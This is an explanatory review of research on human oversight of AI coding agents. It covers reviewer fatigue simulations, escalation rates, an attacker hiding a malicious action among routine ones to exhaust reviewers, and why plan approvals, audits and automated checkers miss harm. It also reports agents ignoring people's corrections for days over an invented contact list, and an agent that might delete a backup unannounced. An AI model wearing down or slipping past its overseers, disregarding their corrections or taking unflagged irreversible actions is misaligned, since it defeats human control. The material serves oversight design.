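Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to coding agents. Turan labelled 42 of 125 possible actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Many were deliberately hard to classify, such as disguised commands to delete files or harmless commands that look alarming.

Turan had a language model judge which actions were dangerous in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real developers might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers.

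In the simulation, a guard made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score. It escalates actions that score above a threshold to a person and lets the rest go ahead. The person catches every dangerous action they review until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan counts as dangerous both actions that should be blocked and actions that need approval.

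| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls. Turan states that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let nothing unsafe through.

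With a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate is 80 of the 125 actions. The assumed catch rate averages 65% over those 80, compared with 48% over all 125. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, asking about 80 catches more of them than asking about all 125, as long as the 80 include more than about 75% of the dangerous ones. Choosing 80 at random would include 64%, so the guard needs to be only somewhat better than chance.

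The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, unlike Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A lower starting rate would let more dangerous actions through, but it wouldn't necessarily change the best escalation rate. If a reviewer catches half as many dangerous actions at every load, s(k) × r(k) halves everywhere and its peak stays in the same place. The best escalation rate depends on how steeply the catch rate falls relative to its starting value.

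Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones to wear the reviewer out. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 of them give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 routine actions. These figures, too, follow from the assumed curve. Turan also assumes that the guard always escalates the malicious action, although a guard that escalates less often is more likely to let it through.

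### A study of real reviewers

Turan proposes measuring the curve in people instead of assuming it. Researchers could randomly assign developers to review 20, 100 or 500 of an agent's actions in a day. They would plant the same dangerous actions at random points in each queue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests as a way to detect worse judgement. They would also need to record how often developers refused harmless actions, to tell a lower d′ from a stricter threshold.

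A test of longer queues would need two versions. In one, all the extra actions would be harmless, as they mostly are when a guard starts asking about less suspicious actions. In the other, the share of dangerous actions would match that of the short queue. If the catch rate fell only in the first version, the cause would be the rarity of dangerous actions. If it fell equally in both, load would be the likelier cause. Giving a random half of the developers a break would help show whether rest restores their accuracy or they have learned to approve everything.

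The study would need nearly 400 planted actions at each load to reliably detect a fall in catch rate from 50% to 40%. It would need more if each developer judged several, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The developers should also have something of their own at stake.

Researchers could then multiply the measured catch rate by the guard's coverage at each load. If the product peaked at 100 queries, the guard should send 100. If it was still rising at 500, the guard should send at least 500, even though each answer would be less reliable.

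## Proposals for overseeing AI agents with limited human attention

Multiplying coverage by catch rate can show how many queries to send a reviewer today, but it treats the reviewer's skill as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": working with AI agents erodes this skill, and current agent designs make the problem worse.

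Part of their argument is that people who approve one step after another get tired and stop paying attention, which rest might fix. Another part is that people who let an agent do their work will get less practice at it and so become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. Rest would not fix that loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less they know about the current situation, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

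Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training could weaken human review further, though they have not observed this. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an AI system did well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could lead agents to produce more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for skill loss comes mostly from people who weren't reviewing agents, such as doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and people who wrote essays with a chatbot. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) did study developers who oversee coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers in that study took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows how developers review now, but not whether they used to review better.

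### Measures for the people who review

Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to change reviewers' working conditions as well as the agents. They did not test their proposals, and most of the support they cite comes from other fields:

| Measure | Support they cite | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate people between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Supervision of several drones at once | None cited |
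| Divide long or high-stakes oversight into shifts | US limits on pilots' duty hours | None cited |
| Choose reviewers with enough expertise to judge the work | General research on overseeing AI | Some, but mixed |
| Separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval | General research on overseeing AI | None cited |
| Remove output targets that discourage scrutiny | General research on overseeing AI | None cited |
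| Track how acceptance changes with fatigue | Ancker and colleagues' study of prescribing alerts | Indirect, from Anthropic's test of permission prompts |

Rotation and shifts could help reviewers who get worse over a session, but would do little about the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved early on, which made up most of the misses. Another drawback is that each new reviewer must work out what the agent has been doing.

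Separating the reviewer from whoever benefits also involves a trade-off. A developer who wants a feature finished has a reason to approve the agent's request that a colleague may not have, but the developer knows what the instruction meant. One compromise would be for the developer to answer questions about the instruction and for the colleague to decide whether to approve anything irreversible.

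The case against output targets is plausible, given the accounts of Cigna's doctors and of content moderators who had only seconds to review each post. But those accounts don't compare reviewers with targets to similar reviewers without them. Without targets, people would probably review fewer items, so an organization would need more reviewers or fewer queries.

Tracking acceptance has the same weakness as any approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues would also watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant. Review speed can also mislead, since the English mammogram readers sped up without a significant change in their cancer detection rate.

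Planted errors test judgement more directly, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know software is timing them could also just leave requests open for longer.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

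The expertise requirement has the most evidence from studies of agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less but more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. The study was small, and people chose how much to delegate, so those who were struggling may have delegated more.

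Anthropic's usage data also suggests that expertise helps. People who knew the subject of a task succeeded more often with Claude Code and recovered more easily from errors. But these results show whether people completed the task, not how well they reviewed the agent's actions.

An October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen and colleagues is less encouraging. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes it as a test of whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Analysts evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative chose the agent's randomly assigned option 86% of the time. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

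Analysts who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time, so the 86% match rate implies that the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. Neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but with only 50 participants, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also casts doubt on another of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals, to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, so the 60% figure probably comes from few cases. People might also be less willing to abandon a written view than a passing remark.

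None of this measures answer quality directly, since both options were defensible, but such choices can have a cumulative effect. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of final recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. These figures measure the quality of the finished analyses, not of people's review of the agent, and the article does not explain how people came to work with or without AI. Still, an agent may be able to make work more accurate while taking over the judgement calls. A reviewer who looked only for errors would notice the improved accuracy but not the agent's influence on those decisions.

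### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can review. Reviewers start to trust the output too readily, approve by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need. This can go on for a long time before a harmful action gets through, so a lack of incidents doesn't show that oversight works.

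The review time needed each hour is the number of agents, times the actions each takes per hour, times the share sent to a person, times the minutes per review. If 10 agents each take 60 actions an hour and send 5% of them to one reviewer, the reviewer gets 30 queries an hour. The median time for the clearer display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 33 seconds. At that rate, 30 queries would take about 17 minutes. With 40 agents, or 20 working twice as fast, the reviewer would need 66 minutes every hour.

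Each review may also take longer when agents pass work to one another, because the reasons for an action can be spread across several agents' records. If any two agents can exchange work, increasing their number from 10 to 40 increases the number of pairs that can do so from 45 to 780.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer at each level of risk. Above that limit, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They do not say what the limit should be, so an organization would have to measure its own reviewers' fatigue, as Turan proposes.

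Another proposal is to compare the errors reviewers catch at their normal load with those they catch when they have enough time. If reviewers miss an error in both conditions, reducing the load won't help them catch it, but clearer evidence or more training might.

Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four AI agents organizing an event spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. People repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated it as evidence that the list was real. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. The human answers were correct, so a higher catch rate would not have helped.

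### Structured review in current practice

Companies and governments have begun to specify when an agent must involve a person. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

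Other companies let reviewers do more than approve or refuse. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that the person can change the action's details or add information. These options could improve answers, because a reviewer who can only approve or refuse may accept a slightly wrong action to keep the work moving.

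Organizations can combine such checkpoints with live monitoring, review of completed batches and help from other AI systems. They can also relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable, an approach called graduated autonomy. But proving reliability takes a lot of checking. If reviewers find no harm in 300 actions, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none harmful, and approvals they clicked through without reading would not count.

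These checkpoints, like the legal duties of human review, do not by themselves limit how many decisions one person handles. A company whose agents often take irreversible actions could implement every checkpoint and still overwhelm its reviewers.

### Review by stakes and reversibility

Reid and colleagues propose letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, new or uncertain, or that affect outsiders. This reserves limited human attention for the actions where mistakes would be most serious. Of the four approaches compared here, it has the best chance of preventing permanent harm.

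Having agents handle routine work leaves people with rare, hard cases for which they are out of practice, which is Bainbridge's objection. For example, a database administrator who used to delete old records every week might now have an agent that handles the routine deletions and asks her only about the live customer database, perhaps twice a year. She has plenty of time for each request, but she no longer works with the database and may not know what has changed. Sending her fewer requests would make this worse.

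Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some ordinary decisions for people, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI. Both take time that the agent was supposed to save, and neither group says how much practice is enough. Planted test cases could show whether an administrator still recognizes a dangerous deletion.

Sorting actions by risk one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, an action that looked acceptable on its own could complete something the user had forbidden.

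### Approval of plans

An agent can propose a plan and carry it out once a person approves it, so the person makes one decision instead of dozens. Claude Code users already reject plans far more often than single commands.

The main danger is that the plan omits the harmful step. A plan to "update the customer database" may not mention deleting a backup, because the agent had no reason to delete it until it ran out of disk space. Reading the plan more carefully would not reveal that step. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and developers who do this are unlikely to look for the step later.

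In a method that Reid and colleagues call "plan-as-code", an agent writes a script instead of acting directly. A separate program runs the script and blocks it from sending data to unauthorized places. They recommend this to prevent leaks of private information, but it could also ensure that only the script a person approved runs. However, the reviewer has to understand a script, which is harder than reading a summary. If something unexpected happens, the agent also needs a new script and another approval.

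### Random audits after the fact

An auditor can examine a random sample of finished work without delaying the agent. The organization sets the sample size, so a busy day need not overload the auditors. Like re-grading, an audit covers actions that seemed harmless at the time, so it can catch problems that other checks miss.

Reid and colleagues propose that auditors reconstruct what happened in a finished task, why it happened and where someone could have intervened. If auditors can't do this with plenty of time, a reviewer probably can't do it while the task is still running.

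Audits are much better suited to recurring faults with reversible effects than to single actions that do irreversible harm. If auditors check 1% of actions, they have a 99% chance of missing the one that deleted a database, and finding it would not restore the data. They would see a recurring fault, on average, at its hundredth occurrence.

### An automated first check

In the last approach, software checks every action and passes only doubtful ones to a person. Human testers stopped far fewer clearly dangerous commands than Claude Code's classifier did, so an automated check can reduce reviewers' workload and catch more harmful actions.

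The most serious objection is that the agent and its checker may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions. If the checker misses 10% of them at random, 10 get through. But if 40 of the 100 result from an error that the checker also makes, it misses all 40 and 6 of the other 60. People never see these 46 actions, because the checker classified them as safe with high confidence.

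In Anthropic's October study, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned position, according to KIberblick. These were judgement calls rather than errors, but they suggest that a second copy of a model is a poor substitute for an independent opinion. Using different companies' models may help only somewhat, because the agents that searched for the invented contact list came from more than one company and the mistake still spread among them.

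Checks that need no judgement are more independent. Ordinary software can confirm that a backup exists before an agent deletes the original, regardless of what either model inferred about the user's wishes. These checks work only for dangers that someone has anticipated.

Random audits could expose shared mistakes because they include actions that the checker allowed. A reviewer who has time for 100 items a day and spends 10 of them on audits would cover 300 allowed actions in six weeks. This would give the reviewer a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 1% of allowed actions, but they would still have to recognize it. Irreversible actions would still need review beforehand.
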